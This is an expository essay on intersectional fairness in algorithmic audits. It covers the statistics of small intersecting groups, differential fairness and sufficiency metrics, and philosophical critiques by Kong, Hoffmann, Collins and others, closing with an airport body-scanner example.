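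In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) agree that researchers use racial categories too uncritically, and they like that the proposal starts from a particular inequality. But they call it a "grave error" to replace race with inferred groups. Race is a social invention, but people still act on it. Because appearance is only one of the three ingredients used to infer the groups, a wealthy Black applicant born in the United States might be placed with most white applicants, even though an interviewer would still see a Black applicant.

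Hanna and colleagues also argue that groups based on housing may not fit employment or criminal justice, where race works differently. People would probably treat the inferred groups as races anyway, as customers of DNA ancestry companies do despite geneticists' warnings. Hanna and colleagues would rather measure race in several ways and choose the measure that suits the harm being studied. For example, the race others perceive may be more useful for studying discrimination than the race a person reports.

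The best reply is to use the inferred groups alongside racial categories, and Benthall and Haynes suggest comparing the two. If the groups and categories differ, either the method has failed to capture race or it has found a form of segregation that official categories miss. Applying the method to contacts at work instead of neighbourhoods could also answer part of the objection about context. But the comparison requires the racial labels that the method was meant to avoid, and people could still treat the new groups as races.

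Hanna and colleagues, who oppose replacing race with inferred groups, have the stronger case. Inferred groups would match race only roughly, and such errors usually shrink the measured gap, as they did when a company guessed caste from surnames. The Dutch audit supports a more modest approach, using inferred groups to decide where to look and known categories to help explain what turns up.

The neighbourhood method would be especially unhelpful for finding discrimination against Black women. Men and women mostly live in the same neighbourhoods, so residential segregation would not reveal sex as an axis, and an auditor would have to add it by hand.

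## How many axes are too many?

An employer that compares applicants by two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups, three age bands and two disability statuses has 2 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 84 groups. If 2,000 people apply and the groups are equal in size, each has about 24 members. The 95% margin of error on a selection rate p in a group of n people is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If an employer has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants and divides them evenly into 84 groups, each group has about 24 people. For a rate of 50% in a group that size, the margin of error is 20 percentage points, so the group's underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. For all the men or all the women, the margin is 3 points. To get a 3-point margin in all 84 groups, the employer would need 84,000 applicants, divided evenly.

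Real groups vary in size, so the smallest are much smaller than average. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) divides people in a US census dataset by gender, and the smaller group has 9,216 members. Dividing by nationality as well reduces the smallest group to 963, and adding race reduces it to 5. Europe may need even more groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gets 2,592 from three characteristics with two values each, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, without counting age.

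Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If the employer treats everyone alike and an auditor tests each of the 84 groups at the usual 5% level, about four will look suspicious by chance. The auditor can guard against this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. But the margin for a group of 24 then grows from 20 points to about 35. If the employer selects half of all applicants but only 20% of disabled Black women over 60, the auditor still could not rule out chance.

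### Does the combination matter?

An auditor could keep the list short by combining axes only where the single-axis figures fail to predict the result. This is hard to test because the auditor must first decide what those figures predict. For example, if an employer selects 40% of white men, 30% of white women and 20% of Black men, the auditor must decide what rate to expect for Black women if race and sex do not interact.

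If an employer selects 40% of white men, 30% of white women and 20% of Black men, an additive model subtracts 10 points for being a woman and 20 for being Black, and predicts a rate of 10% for Black women. A multiplicative model multiplies the white men's rate by 3/4 for being a woman and by 1/2 for being Black, and predicts 15%. If the employer actually selects 12% of Black women, they do better than the additive model predicts and worse than the multiplicative model predicts. Statisticians call a departure from the prediction an interaction, and here its direction depends on the model.

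Neither model is correct in general. The additive model's result is easier to express as a number of people, here two more hires per 100 Black women than the model predicted. The multiplicative model fits better with the impact ratios in New York's hiring audits. The auditor should choose a model before looking at the data, because afterwards it is too easy to pick the one that gives the preferred answer.

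Interactions also take a lot of data to detect. With 500 applicants in each of the four groups, the margin of error on the additive interaction is about 7 points, so the auditor could not distinguish 12% from the predicted 10%. The shortfall from 15% would not be statistically significant either. But the gap between 12% and white men's 40% is far too large to be due to chance. An auditor who found no interaction would still be wrong to drop Black women from the report, because even if the additive model were exactly right, the employer would be selecting only one Black woman in ten.

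The additive and multiplicative models are sometimes wrong in the same direction. In 2013, for every $100 that white men earned in the US, white women earned $78, Black men about $75 and Black women $64, according to Gasdaglis and Madva's *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal*. Black women earned the least of the four groups, but still more than the $53 predicted by the additive model or the $59 predicted by the multiplicative one. The figures can also be read as showing that white men earned more than one would expect from adding the advantage of being white to the advantage of being male. The arithmetic supports both readings, and Gasdaglis and Madva prefer the second.

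The clearest interactions are those in which an effect changes direction. Gasdaglis and Madva describe a 2014 experiment by the sociologist David Pedulla, who asked people to suggest a starting salary for an assistant manager at a shop. The applicant was called either Brad Miller or Darnell Jackson, and had led either a student advisory council or a gay student advisory council. People suggested less for the straight Black man and the gay white man than for the straight white man, but not for the gay Black man. So being gay lowered the white applicant's suggested salary but not the Black applicant's. GPT-3.5 showed a similar reversal, in which being Black lowered men's scores and raised women's. A reversal is an interaction whether effects are added or multiplied, and it is where analyzing one axis at a time misses the most.

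An interaction in selection rates still doesn't prove discrimination, since the groups might differ in experience or apply for different jobs. One response is to treat intersectionality as a claim about cause and effect. Gasdaglis and Madva cite the philosophers Liam Kofi Bright, Daniel Malinsky and Morgan Thompson, who proposed this in 2016. They draw such claims as diagrams, with arrows from causes to effects, so that researchers can test the claims. For the employer above, the causal question is whether changing an applicant's sex, with everything else fixed, would change the chance of selection by a different amount for Black applicants than for white ones.

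Some critics doubt that race or sex can be a cause, since nobody can change a person's race and keep the rest of the person's life the same. Experiments like Pedulla's avoid part of this problem by changing only what the employer believes about the applicant. They can show that a combination of characteristics matters to a decision-maker, but they don't measure what happened to the applicant before applying.

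### Differential fairness

If an auditor does decide to combine many axes, there are broader groups to check as well as the 84 small ones: women, disabled women, Black people over 40 and so on. Counting every level, the example has 3 × 8 × 4 × 3 − 1 = 287 groups. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, propose a measure that covers all of them by testing only the smallest. They call it differential fairness. For every decision d, and every two of the smallest groups a and b, it requires

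e^(−ε) ≤ P(D = d | A = a) / P(D = d | A = b) ≤ e^ε

The auditor reports the smallest value of ε (epsilon) that satisfies this. If every group has the same rates, ε is 0. A ratio of 0.8 between selection rates, the threshold in the EEOC's guidelines, corresponds to an ε of 0.22. For the employer that selects 40% of white men and 12% of Black women, ε is ln(40/12), or 1.2.

Foulds and colleagues proved that leaving out axes can never make ε larger. The selection rate for women, for example, is an average of the rates for the smaller groups of women, so it lies between the lowest and highest of those rates. The same holds for men, so the ratio between women and men can't be more extreme than the largest ratio between the smaller groups. An auditor who finds a low ε for the 84 groups therefore knows that the other 203 are within the same limit.

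The guarantee doesn't work in reverse, as their example of an imaginary university shows.

| Share admitted | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) | 88% |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 72% |
| Both races | 78% | 83% | |

The university admits gender A more often than gender B within each race but less often overall, because three-quarters of gender A's applicants belong to race 2, which it admits less often. Comparing applicants by gender alone is therefore misleading, since it makes gender B look favored. The value of ε is 0.23 for gender alone and 0.87 for race alone. It rises to 1.51 for the four combined groups, because the university rejects people of race 2 and gender B 4.5 times as often as people of race 1 and gender A.

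Training a model to meet the standard somewhat reduces its accuracy. On the census data, an ordinary model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 with 83.9% accuracy. When Foulds and colleagues trained it with a target ε of 0.22, accuracy fell to 82.3%. But ε for the model's final decisions fell only from 2.1 to 1.7, which still allows one group to get some outcome five times as often as another. On the COMPAS data, a model trained for exact equality did meet the 0.22 standard, and accuracy fell from 70.0% to 68.6%.

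The measure can also exaggerate small differences, because it compares rates of unfavourable decisions as well as favourable ones. A lender that approves 99% of one group and 98% of another easily satisfies the EEOC's ratio, but it refuses the second group twice as often, so ε is 0.69. Whether that value exaggerates the difference depends on how much a refusal matters.

Small samples are a more serious problem. If the employer gave every applicant in the 84 groups of 24 the same 50% chance, about one group would have 18 or more members selected and about one would have 6 or fewer, by luck alone. The ratio between those two groups' selection rates would be about three to one, and ε would be about 1.1. A fair employer would therefore look nearly as bad as the one that selected 40% of white men and 12% of Black women. If some group had nobody selected, ε would be infinite.

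Some people would also reject the premise that groups should have equal outcomes. Foulds and colleagues assume that groups don't differ substantially in potential, and that most differences in measured merit come from poverty, racism and other unfair conditions. They offer two variants for people who don't assume this. One compares groups only within a unit such as a university department. The other subtracts the ε of the data from the ε of the model's decisions to measure the disparity the model added.

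### Borrowing from larger groups

A group of 24 is less of a problem if the other 1,976 applicants contain information about it. In a multilevel model, an analyst first predicts each group's rate from the general effects of race, sex, age and disability, then adjusts the prediction towards the group's own figures. The adjustment is larger when the group is larger. In a simplified form,

estimate = w × (the group's own rate) + (1 − w) × (the predicted rate)

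where w = t²/(t² + s²). Here s is the typical chance error in the group's own rate, and t is how far groups typically depart from the general pattern.

Suppose the general pattern implies a 40% selection rate for disabled Asian women over 60, but the employer selects 6 of 24, or 25%. The chance error is about 10 points. If groups typically depart from the pattern by 5 points, w, the weight on the observed rate, is 0.2 and the estimate is 37%. With 2,400 such women and the same observed rate, w would be 0.96 and the estimate just under 26%.

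The estimate of 37% is the best guess if this group is like the others. But if the employer discriminates against these women in particular, which is the kind of harm Crenshaw accused courts of missing, the estimate obscures most of the evidence. An analyst who uses a multilevel model should therefore publish the uncertainty range and the raw count of 6 out of 24 beside the estimate.

Borrowing information from related groups works well for measuring overall unfairness. Foulds and colleagues estimated ε from 1% of the census data and compared the result with estimates from all of it. Simple counting was off by 2.1 on average and their multilevel model by 0.34. On the COMPAS data the errors were 0.54 and 0.39, but an ordinary regression without the group adjustments had an error of only 0.21 when they averaged over its uncertainty. These errors partly measure agreement between methods, because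 they treated the median of all their methods' full-data estimates as the truth. The multilevel model was also among the most accurate in a test with simulated outcomes, where they knew the true value. However, they had made related groups similar in the simulation, which favours a method that borrows from them.

### What a small-sample test should do

Himmelreich and colleagues examine groups that are too small for their measured rates to mean much. In the extreme case, a group of one, a model's accuracy is either 0% or 100%. They propose three conditions for any fairness metric that covers intersectional groups, and find that several existing metrics fail at least one.

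The first is minimal justice, which means the standard must not be lower for some groups than for others. The criterion of Kearns and colleagues fails this requirement because it weights each gap by the group's size, so a group one-tenth the size of another can have a gap ten times as large and still pass.

The second, consistent conceptualisation, requires a metric to match the idea of fairness behind it. Himmelreich and colleagues discuss a metric by Molina and Loiseau that limits how many people can expect to face discrimination above a chosen level. A model can satisfy this metric while treating a few people extremely badly. If fairness means equality, the metric allows exceptions to fairness rather than measuring it.

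The third is incentive compatibility. A company shouldn't be able to get a good score by collecting less data or making predictions it knows are wrong. Suppose a model is right about 85% of people overall but only 15% of a group that makes up 1% of the data. On the Kearns criterion, the group scores 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007, which passes at a tolerance of 0.01. If the company collects more data until the group makes up 20% of the total, and the model's accuracy stays the same both within and outside the group, the score rises above 0.1 and the company fails.

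Himmelreich and colleagues checked this on real datasets by adding members of small groups a tenth at a time. In two of the four datasets they report in detail, measured unfairness rose for every small group, and in the other two it rose for most. When they added people from all groups evenly, measured unfairness stayed level or fell. An auditor could avoid this problem by using each group's share of the real population instead of its share of the data, but the standard would still be weaker for small groups.

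Their own proposal replaces equality with sufficiency. A model must be good enough for every group, say right at least 70% of the time, but need not be equally good for all. They give two versions with different burdens of proof. The optimist presumes that the model is good enough and fails it only if some group's accuracy is clearly below 70%. The pessimist presumes the opposite and passes the model only if every group's accuracy is clearly above 70%. "Clearly" means by more than 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n), where m is the group's measured accuracy and n is its size. The table shows what this implies for a small group and a large one.

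| Members | The optimist fails the model if it is right about | The pessimist accepts the group if the model is right about |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12 or fewer (50%) | 20 or more (83%) |
| 1,000 | 675 or fewer (67.5%) | 724 or more (72.4%) |

For the large group, the two versions nearly agree. For the small one, they disagree about any result from 13 to 19.

With 84 groups of 24, neither version is much help. If the model's true accuracy for one group were 60%, well below the standard, the optimist would detect it only about a fifth of the time, and even less often after the necessary correction for false alarms. The pessimist would almost always block a good model, since one that was truly right 90% of the time in every group would have less than a 0.1% chance of passing the test in all 84. The pessimist needs no correction for false alarms because a single bad group is enough to block the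 model.

Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge that the optimist's version could reward a company for having little data, since that makes it harder to show that it discriminates. To test this, they trained models on 18 public datasets, found the group that determined each score, and retrained the models with 10%, 20% and so on up to all of that group's data. Scores mostly rose as they added data, even on the optimist's version. This is mildly reassuring, but they measured accuracy partly on the same people they had trained the models on, and in two datasets the group that determined the score had only one or two members.

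The choice of version also affects which group stands out. In the census data, the optimist's score depended on 4,256 white men in their fifties, for whom the models were right 80% of the time. The pessimist's score depended on ten men in their sixties whose race was listed as "other". The models were right about them roughly 87% of the time, but ten people are too few to rule out a much lower figure. An auditor looking for proven failures would investigate the first group, while one deciding where to collect more data would start with the second.

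The formula is unreliable for tiny groups. If a group has one member and the model is right about that person, the margin of error is zero, so even the pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy for that group is 100%. An exact calculation would show only that accuracy is probably above 5%. Himmelreich and colleagues describe their metrics as illustrations, and anyone who adopts them should use exact margins. Their conditions are more useful than their formulas because the conditions rule out the easiest solution for small groups, which is to expect less from a model when fewer people are affected.

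They also take the list of groups as given, so their conditions cover how to treat a small group on the list but not whether to include it.

### Must the division end at the individual?

With unlimited data, there would be no statistical reason to stop adding axes. Cho (2013), in *Post Intersectionality*, writes that scholars outside law have used the theory to explain hierarchy for "any limitless combination of identities". This invites the objection that if analysts must combine race and sex because Black women's experience differs from white women's, they must also add class because poor Black women's experience differs from rich Black women's. The same argument applies to religion, disability, sexuality and anything else that affects people's lives.

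Gasdaglis and Madva quote the legal scholar Nancy Ehrenreich, who wrote in 2002 that identity groups tend to keep splitting into smaller ones, so that in the end the individual may be the only "coherent category" left. The judge in the General Motors case had a related worry, that a Pandora's box of discrimination claims would open. Gasdaglis and Madva point out that the same logic could also leave no claims. They imagine twelve Asian American women who sue over racial and sexual harassment. The employer replies that some are of Vietnamese heritage and others Chinese, some middle-class and others working-class, some straight and others queer. If every difference changes the nature of the discrimination, no two of the women have suffered the same kind, and they can't sue together.

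One response is to accept the conclusion and stop thinking in groups. On this individualist view, fairness means judging each person on their merits, and sorting people by race or sex is part of the problem. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young answered this view in 1994. She argued that without some idea of women as a group, nobody can describe oppression as systematic, and what happens to each woman looks like her own bad luck. This is a good reason to keep some groups, but it doesn't help us choose which ones.

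Dividing groups down to individuals does not give a natural stopping point either. Gasdaglis and Madva imagine a woman called Reema, whose situation differs when she is employed or unemployed, young or old, or the only member of a minority in the room. If such differences require dividing groups, they require dividing Reema too. An auditor who measured accuracy for each individual would also learn little, since any model that makes a mistake is 0% accurate for one person and 100% accurate for another.

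Høghøj argues in *Between 'Lived Experience' and 'Categories of Oppression'* that many of the theory's problems arise because people have turned an answer to one specific problem into a general theory of identity. This considerably weakens the regress, because the endless division of groups starts only if every characteristic interacts with every other one everywhere. Crenshaw showed that race and sex together explained what happened to Black women at General Motors, but that doesn't establish the broader claim.

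Gasdaglis and Madva reach a similar position by treating intersectionality as a guide to research. They say investigators should proceed *as if* social categories might always affect one another, with the aim of exposing and resisting injustice, but should use evidence to decide whether two categories do so in a given case. Pedulla could look for an interaction between race and sexuality without assuming that he would find one, or that height and religion interact too. This removes the contradiction, but an auditor who follows the advice will always have another axis to test.

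### Replies that say where to stop

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen limits the concept of group discrimination to socially salient groups. A group is socially salient if perceived membership in it matters to how people deal with one another across a wide range of settings. Race and sex clearly qualify, but month of birth does not. This test is a practical way to draw up a first list of axes, and it excludes most of the absurd combinations critics raise.

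Social salience is less useful for deciding which combinations to test. "Black women" is a familiar category with its own stereotypes, but it is unclear whether "Muslims over 40" is. Gasdaglis and Madva give the example of a chief executive who writes to the personnel department that older Muslims, unlike younger Muslims or older Christians, won't fit in. The group then matters a great deal at that company, even if it doesn't matter anywhere else. Software can also harm people who share no recognised identity. The Dutch rule that flagged vocational students living near their parents singled out a group few people would have called socially salient, and its ethnic make-up was discovered only because somebody checked.

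The other reply starts from structural disadvantage, meaning the rules and institutions that hold people back. Ehrenreich took this direction. *Theorizing the Connections Among Systems of Subordination*, a symposium on her work, is about how racism, sexism, class prejudice and homophobia support one another. An analyst who begins with such a mechanism has a reason to stop dividing a group once the mechanism affects everyone in it the same way. If a manager harassed all twelve Asian American women because of one stereotype about Asian women, their differences in class and ancestry are irrelevant to the claim. But if he harassed only those who spoke little English, because they were less likely to complain, language belongs in the analysis.

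This is the better of the two stopping rules when someone knows how the harm happens. Often nobody does, as in the hiring audits, where researchers could see that GPT-3.5 gave Black men lower scores but not why. An auditor who doesn't know the cause needs a limit based on the data.

The auditor can set a limit by deciding in advance the smallest gap that would matter. A margin of error of 10 percentage points requires about 96 people per group, so 2,000 applicants are enough for about 20 equal groups. That is too few applicants to test all 84 groups formed by combining the four axes, but enough to test each pair of axes separately. Sex and race make 14 groups of about 143 people, with a margin of 8 points. Race and age make the most groups, 21, with about 95 people each. The six pairs contain 65 groups in all, so about three false alarms are likely, and the auditor should check any suspicious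 result on the next round of applicants before acting on it. Testing three axes at once would need a specific reason, such as a complaint from older disabled women, and probably more data.

Judge Hogan also stopped at two characteristics, but his limit decided who could sue, while the auditor's limit restricts only what can be measured and rises with the number of applicants. When a group is too small, the auditor should report that there is too little data to settle the question, not that the group passed. The small number of Black women in Tommie Moore's case against Hughes Helicopters was no evidence that the company had treated them fairly. Other evidence may still settle the question. The chief executive's memo would be strong evidence of discrimination even if only one Muslim over 40 had ever applied.

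The limit also disappears when an auditor can invent the applicants. An and colleagues generated about 361,000 fictitious résumés to test GPT-3.5, enough for more than 4,000 in each of the 84 groups. The difficulty in such tests is signalling so many characteristics on one résumé without making it look strange.

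## Does adding demographic labels capture what intersectionality means?

Labels such as race and sex can show which groups a system treats worse. Intersectionality is also a theory of why this happens, and some of its scholars say that fairness research has dropped the theory and kept only the identity categories. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023) quotes a paper whose researchers joined each person's ethnicity to their marital status "for intersectional fairness", creating a variable called EthnicMarital. The variable lets them compare groups such as unmarried Black people and married white people, but it doesn't explain why a system would treat them differently.

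### A theory about power

The American sociologist Patricia Hill Collins introduced the phrase "matrix of domination" in *Black Feminist Thought in the Matrix of Domination* (1990). It refers to the whole social arrangement in which racism, sexism and class oppression arise and support one another.

In later work, including *The Difference That Power Makes* (Hill Collins, 2017), Collins divides power into four domains. Mortgage lending can illustrate them:

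- Structural power is the way institutions distribute resources. Past segregation left many Black families with less valuable homes.
- Disciplinary power works through rules, such as a minimum deposit.
- Cultural power works through ideas that make the arrangement seem normal, such as a picture of the typical homeowner as a married white man.
- Interpersonal power is about how people treat one another. A loan officer might be less helpful to a Black woman.

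A table of approval rates by race and sex combines the effects of all four. A bank that saw a gap in the table wouldn't know whether to change its deposit rule or retrain its loan officers.

Cho, Crenshaw and McCall (2013), in *Toward a Field of Intersectionality Studies*, call intersectionality an "analytic sensibility", a way of thinking about sameness and difference in relation to power. They quote Chun, Lipsitz and Shin, who write that intersectionality "primarily concerns the way things work rather than who people are". For example, the label "Black women" could not explain how past exclusion led to Black women losing their jobs at General Motors, but the seniority rule could.

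Cho and colleagues find it "curious" that people came to see intersectionality as a theory of endlessly overlapping identities, since much of the early work was explicitly about structures, but they admit that some of their own writing may have encouraged this view.

### Scholars disagree about categories

Intersectionality has no agreed position on labels. McCall (2005), in *The Complexity of Intersectionality*, describes three approaches to them.

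Some scholars distrust all categories, an approach McCall calls anticategorical. They point out that researchers once divided gender into men and women, then asked what distinguishes the two, and came to recognize many more genders. If dividing people into categories helps create inequality, taking the categories apart may help reduce it. But a scholar who rejects every category has no groups to compare, so can't measure a pay gap.

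In the intracategorical approach, scholars study one neglected group closely, as Crenshaw did in her work on violence against women of color. They keep the categories but pay attention to differences within the group. This is a good way to learn how a rule, such as the shelter's English requirement, harms people, but a poor way to measure how much more often it harms them than it harms others.

McCall's own approach, which she calls intercategorical, provisionally uses existing categories to compare many groups. Researchers then test whether a combination of categories matters, and sometimes they will find that the broad groups are good enough. McCall used this approach to study wages in American cities in 1989. The table compares the pay gap between men and women in two of these cities with the average for urban areas.

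| | All workers | College-educated | Not college-educated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Smaller | Larger | Smaller |
| Detroit | Larger | Smaller | Larger |

In the figures for all workers, women did relatively well in Dallas, but college-educated women did not. McCall then connected the gaps to the local economies. For places like Detroit, a heavily unionised city that had lost much of its industry, she suggested affirmative action and equal pay for comparable work. For places like Dallas, she thought campaigns for a higher minimum wage might be more suitable, though she did not test any of these remedies.

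A fairness audit that compares many groups resembles McCall's approach, so such comparisons can be part of an intersectional analysis. But McCall also asked what produced the gaps between groups, which many audits don't do.

### What 30 papers discussed

Ovalle and colleagues examined how much of the theory fairness researchers use. They searched Google Scholar for "intersectionality machine learning", took 75 relevant papers, and kept the 30 published in AI journals, conferences and similar venues. They then looked for six themes from a book by Collins and Sirma Bilge, using three or four questions for each, such as whether the paper mentions power. They counted a paper as engaging with a theme if it addressed at least one of that theme's questions, even implicitly.

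| Theme | Share of the 30 papers |
|---|---|
| Complexity, such as considering many groups | 97% |
| Social inequality | 83% |
| Social justice | 83% |
| Relationality, or how groups, institutions and researchers' choices affect one another | 60% |
| Social context | 57% |
| Power | 53% |

Of the 22 papers that cited scholarship on intersectionality, 64% engaged with power, compared with 25% of the other eight. (The article later gives 53% for papers that cite this scholarship, but that is the share of all 30.) Only 7% of the 30 papers answered three or more of the questions about relationality.

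The review supports the charge that fairness researchers concentrate on combining groups, though the percentages are rough because they come from one search phrase and a small sample, and some papers may have had only one rater. The low bar probably makes the papers look more thorough than they were, and one mentioned power only in its abstract.

The review also can't show whether discussing power makes research more useful. Ovalle and colleagues describe *Gender Shades* as a study of intersecting subgroups rather than of intersectionality, yet large improvements for darker-skinned women followed that audit.

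Without rejecting comparisons between subgroups, Ovalle and colleagues reasonably ask researchers to state the social assumptions behind their statistics. For example, when Foulds and colleagues use data from larger groups to make estimates for smaller ones, they assume that patterns among white women and Black men also apply to Black women, a claim Crenshaw disputed.

### Kong's arguments against parity

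The philosopher Youjin Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, criticises a common definition. It counts a model as intersectionally fair if some statistic, such as the selection rate, is about equal across all intersectional groups. One of Kong's arguments is that this definition leaves out oppression:

1. Intersectionality is mainly about how forms of oppression combine.
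2. To equalise a statistic across groups, a developer needs to know people's attributes but nothing about oppression.
3. So a developer can meet the definition without addressing the oppression that caused the bias.

This is convincing, because a company could fix its face-analysis software by buying more photographs of darker-skinned women and still employ hardly any such women as engineers.

Kong also says that the definition diverts attention from oppression. That is a claim about how people behave, and the response to *Gender Shades* is some evidence against it, because the error rates gave people a reason to ask why the training photographs were so unrepresentative. Kong suggests that the low-paid workers who collect photographs may unconsciously pick more white and male faces, but she has no data on how those workers chose. Even a critic of labels can lose track of what a label stands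 for. Kong describes the worst-served group in the audit as Black women, although the audit measured skin type, not race.

Her next argument is a dilemma:

1. Anyone who equalises a statistic across groups must either include every possible group or select some of them.
2. Including every possible group means dividing people until each group has one member.
3. Selecting some groups is arbitrary, and repeats the fairness gerrymandering that the definition was meant to prevent.
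4. So the definition fails either way.

Kong imagines a company whose hiring model was trained on 25 years of records. Asian men with work visas and degrees from East Coast universities did well there, while Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees did badly. The company has to decide whether the second group needs protection or the pattern is a coincidence.

The third premise is the weak one. Kong is right that a group still matters when the data contain few of its members, but people can disagree about a selection without its being arbitrary. The company might have evidence that managers refused to promote Asian women, but no evidence that they cared which coast a man had studied on. Kong also makes a selection, since she wants research to start from racism, sexism and other forms of oppression. If evidence of oppression can justify her selection, it can also justify an auditor's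 list of groups.

Finally, Kong argues that equal rates can preserve inequality. Suppose 30 white men and three Black women apply to a graduate programme in philosophy, a field with very few Black women. If the programme admits a third of each group, it takes ten white men and one Black woman. Black women then make up one in eleven of those admitted, the same share as among the applicants. Kong suggests that a fair model might admit two or all three of the Black women.

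The example shows that equal rates are not enough, but not that unequal rates are the best remedy. The Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023, so an American university would have trouble adopting Kong's suggestion. If the programme persuaded nine Black women to apply, it could admit three of them, which would match the rate for white men. This would also address Kong's concern about the conditions that discourage Black women from applying.

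She calls equalising rates "weak" fairness and accepts that it is a step forward. "Strong" fairness would mean using algorithms to challenge oppression. For example, a tool that predicts reoffending might help courts decide who needs treatment for drug use instead of who should stay in prison longer. An auditor who only compared error rates would have no reason to suggest this use.

### Hoffmann's comparison with the law

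Kong mainly argues against a definition. Hoffmann (2019) argues in *Where fairness fails* that fairness research has inherited three limits from American anti-discrimination law. The table sets out the premises and conclusions.

| The law | Fairness research | Hoffmann's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Courts look for a culprit who caused the harm | Researchers look for bad data or a bad algorithm | Both leave wider social conditions alone |
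| Courts consider one axis at a time and ask who is disadvantaged | Researchers often do the same, or combine axes mechanically | Both overlook how institutions create advantages |
| The law protects rights, opportunities and resources | Researchers study decisions about things like jobs and loans | Both neglect harms such as insults to people's dignity |

The comparison about culprits fits disparate treatment better than disparate impact. But even in a disparate impact case, a court can strike down a hiring test but won't repair the schools that left some applicants unprepared for it.

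Hoffmann's best example of advantage is that richer people have more time and money to contest a mistake. Suppose a welfare agency's software wrongly flags 10% of better-off claimants and the same share of poorer claimants for fraud. If half of the wrongly flagged better-off claimants but only a tenth of the poorer ones get the decision reversed, 5% of better-off claimants and 9% of poorer claimants remain wrongly flagged. An auditor who compared the software's error rates would find them equal. But the auditor could find the gap by adding class as an axis and checking again after appeals, so the example is also an argument for measuring more.

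Hoffmann's point about dignity draws on the scholar Safiya Noble, who found that a Google search for "black girls" returned degrading results. Nobody lost a job or a loan, so there was no selection rate to compare. Researchers can measure some harms of this kind, as Seth and colleagues did when they counted how often each caste appeared in GPT-4 Turbo's stories. But they would have to ask the people concerned how insulting the results are, because a count doesn't measure that.

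Hoffmann doesn't think these limits are impossible to overcome, and she accepts that rights, opportunities and resources should be part of any solution.

### The case for keeping labels

A measurement can reveal a harm without explaining it, and that is often enough to start an investigation. Sometimes it can also help explain the harm. For instance, an employer could use Keita and colleagues' breakdown of the salary gap to decide whether to hide names or rewrite descriptions.

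Another reply to the critics is that nobody meant equal error rates to be sufficient. This is true of some researchers, including Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, who did not try to correct discrimination already in the data. The reply is weaker for papers that present a formula as a definition of intersectional fairness, because readers could assume that a model satisfying the formula is fair. Researchers could avoid much of Kong's criticism by calling their formulas tests rather than definitions.

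The strongest reason to keep labels is that some harms are very hard to find without them. In the Dutch student-grant audit, the researchers could not tell whom the rule had harmed until they consulted national statistics on ethnic background. However, according to Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences*, most companies' legal and policy teams advise against collecting sensitive demographic data unless the law requires it.

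Cho and colleagues describe similar concerns about European politics. The political scientist Mieke Verloo warns that when governments in Britain and France base equality policies on institutions instead of identities, ethnic minorities may have less room to make complex claims. Gail Lewis argues that feminists in continental Europe have pushed Black women out of debates about intersectionality, partly by treating race as a concept that applies only in Britain and the United States. In both cases, people stopped using a category while the inequality it described continued.

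Critics and auditors could agree on much in practice. Cho and colleagues don't see scientific methods as incompatible with intersectionality, and developers who follow Wang's 2025 advice to justify each axis separately need to know something about that axis's history.

### An airport body scanner

One of Kong's examples shows how an analysis of power might change the choice of axes. At American airports, a security officer selected "male" or "female" before scanning a passenger, and the software then looked for anything unusual for a body of that sex. Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary trans scholar, was likely to trigger an alarm whichever option the officer chose. ProPublica also reported in 2019 that the scanners were prone to false alarms for Afros, braids and twists, which are popular hairstyles among Black women.

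An auditor with a standard list would compare false alarms by race and sex. One who asked how the system exercises power would add gender identity, because the system forces everyone into two categories and treats people who fit neither as a possible threat. This auditor would also add hairstyle, because "unusual" may depend on whose hair the designers had in mind, and might add disability if the software flags artificial limbs, or religion if it flags turbans.

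Kong argues that nobody can equalise false alarms for nonbinary passengers while the system has no such category. This is true if the only data come from the scanner's own records. Suppose 1% of the passengers officers record as female are trans or nonbinary, and the scanner wrongly flags 60% of them but only 5% of the rest. The false alarm rate for everyone recorded as female would be about 5.6%, so the problem would barely show. An auditor could get around this by recruiting volunteers, asking them to describe their own gender, and sending them through the scanner.

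Much of the audit would stay the same. Race and sex would remain on the list, and the auditor would still have to combine them with gender identity to find out what happens to Black nonbinary passengers. The groups would still be small, and the auditor would need to protect people who didn't want an airport or a government to know that they were trans.

An auditor could also have found most of these axes by reading passengers' complaints, without any theory of oppression. The theory is more useful for questioning the design. Someone who thought only about labels might ask for a third option on the officer's screen, but thinking about power might lead them to ask why the officer has to choose at all, and whether the manufacturer could train the software to find hidden objects on any body. Even with that change, an auditor would still need separate false-alarm rates for men, women, and trans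 and nonbinary passengers to check that it had worked.
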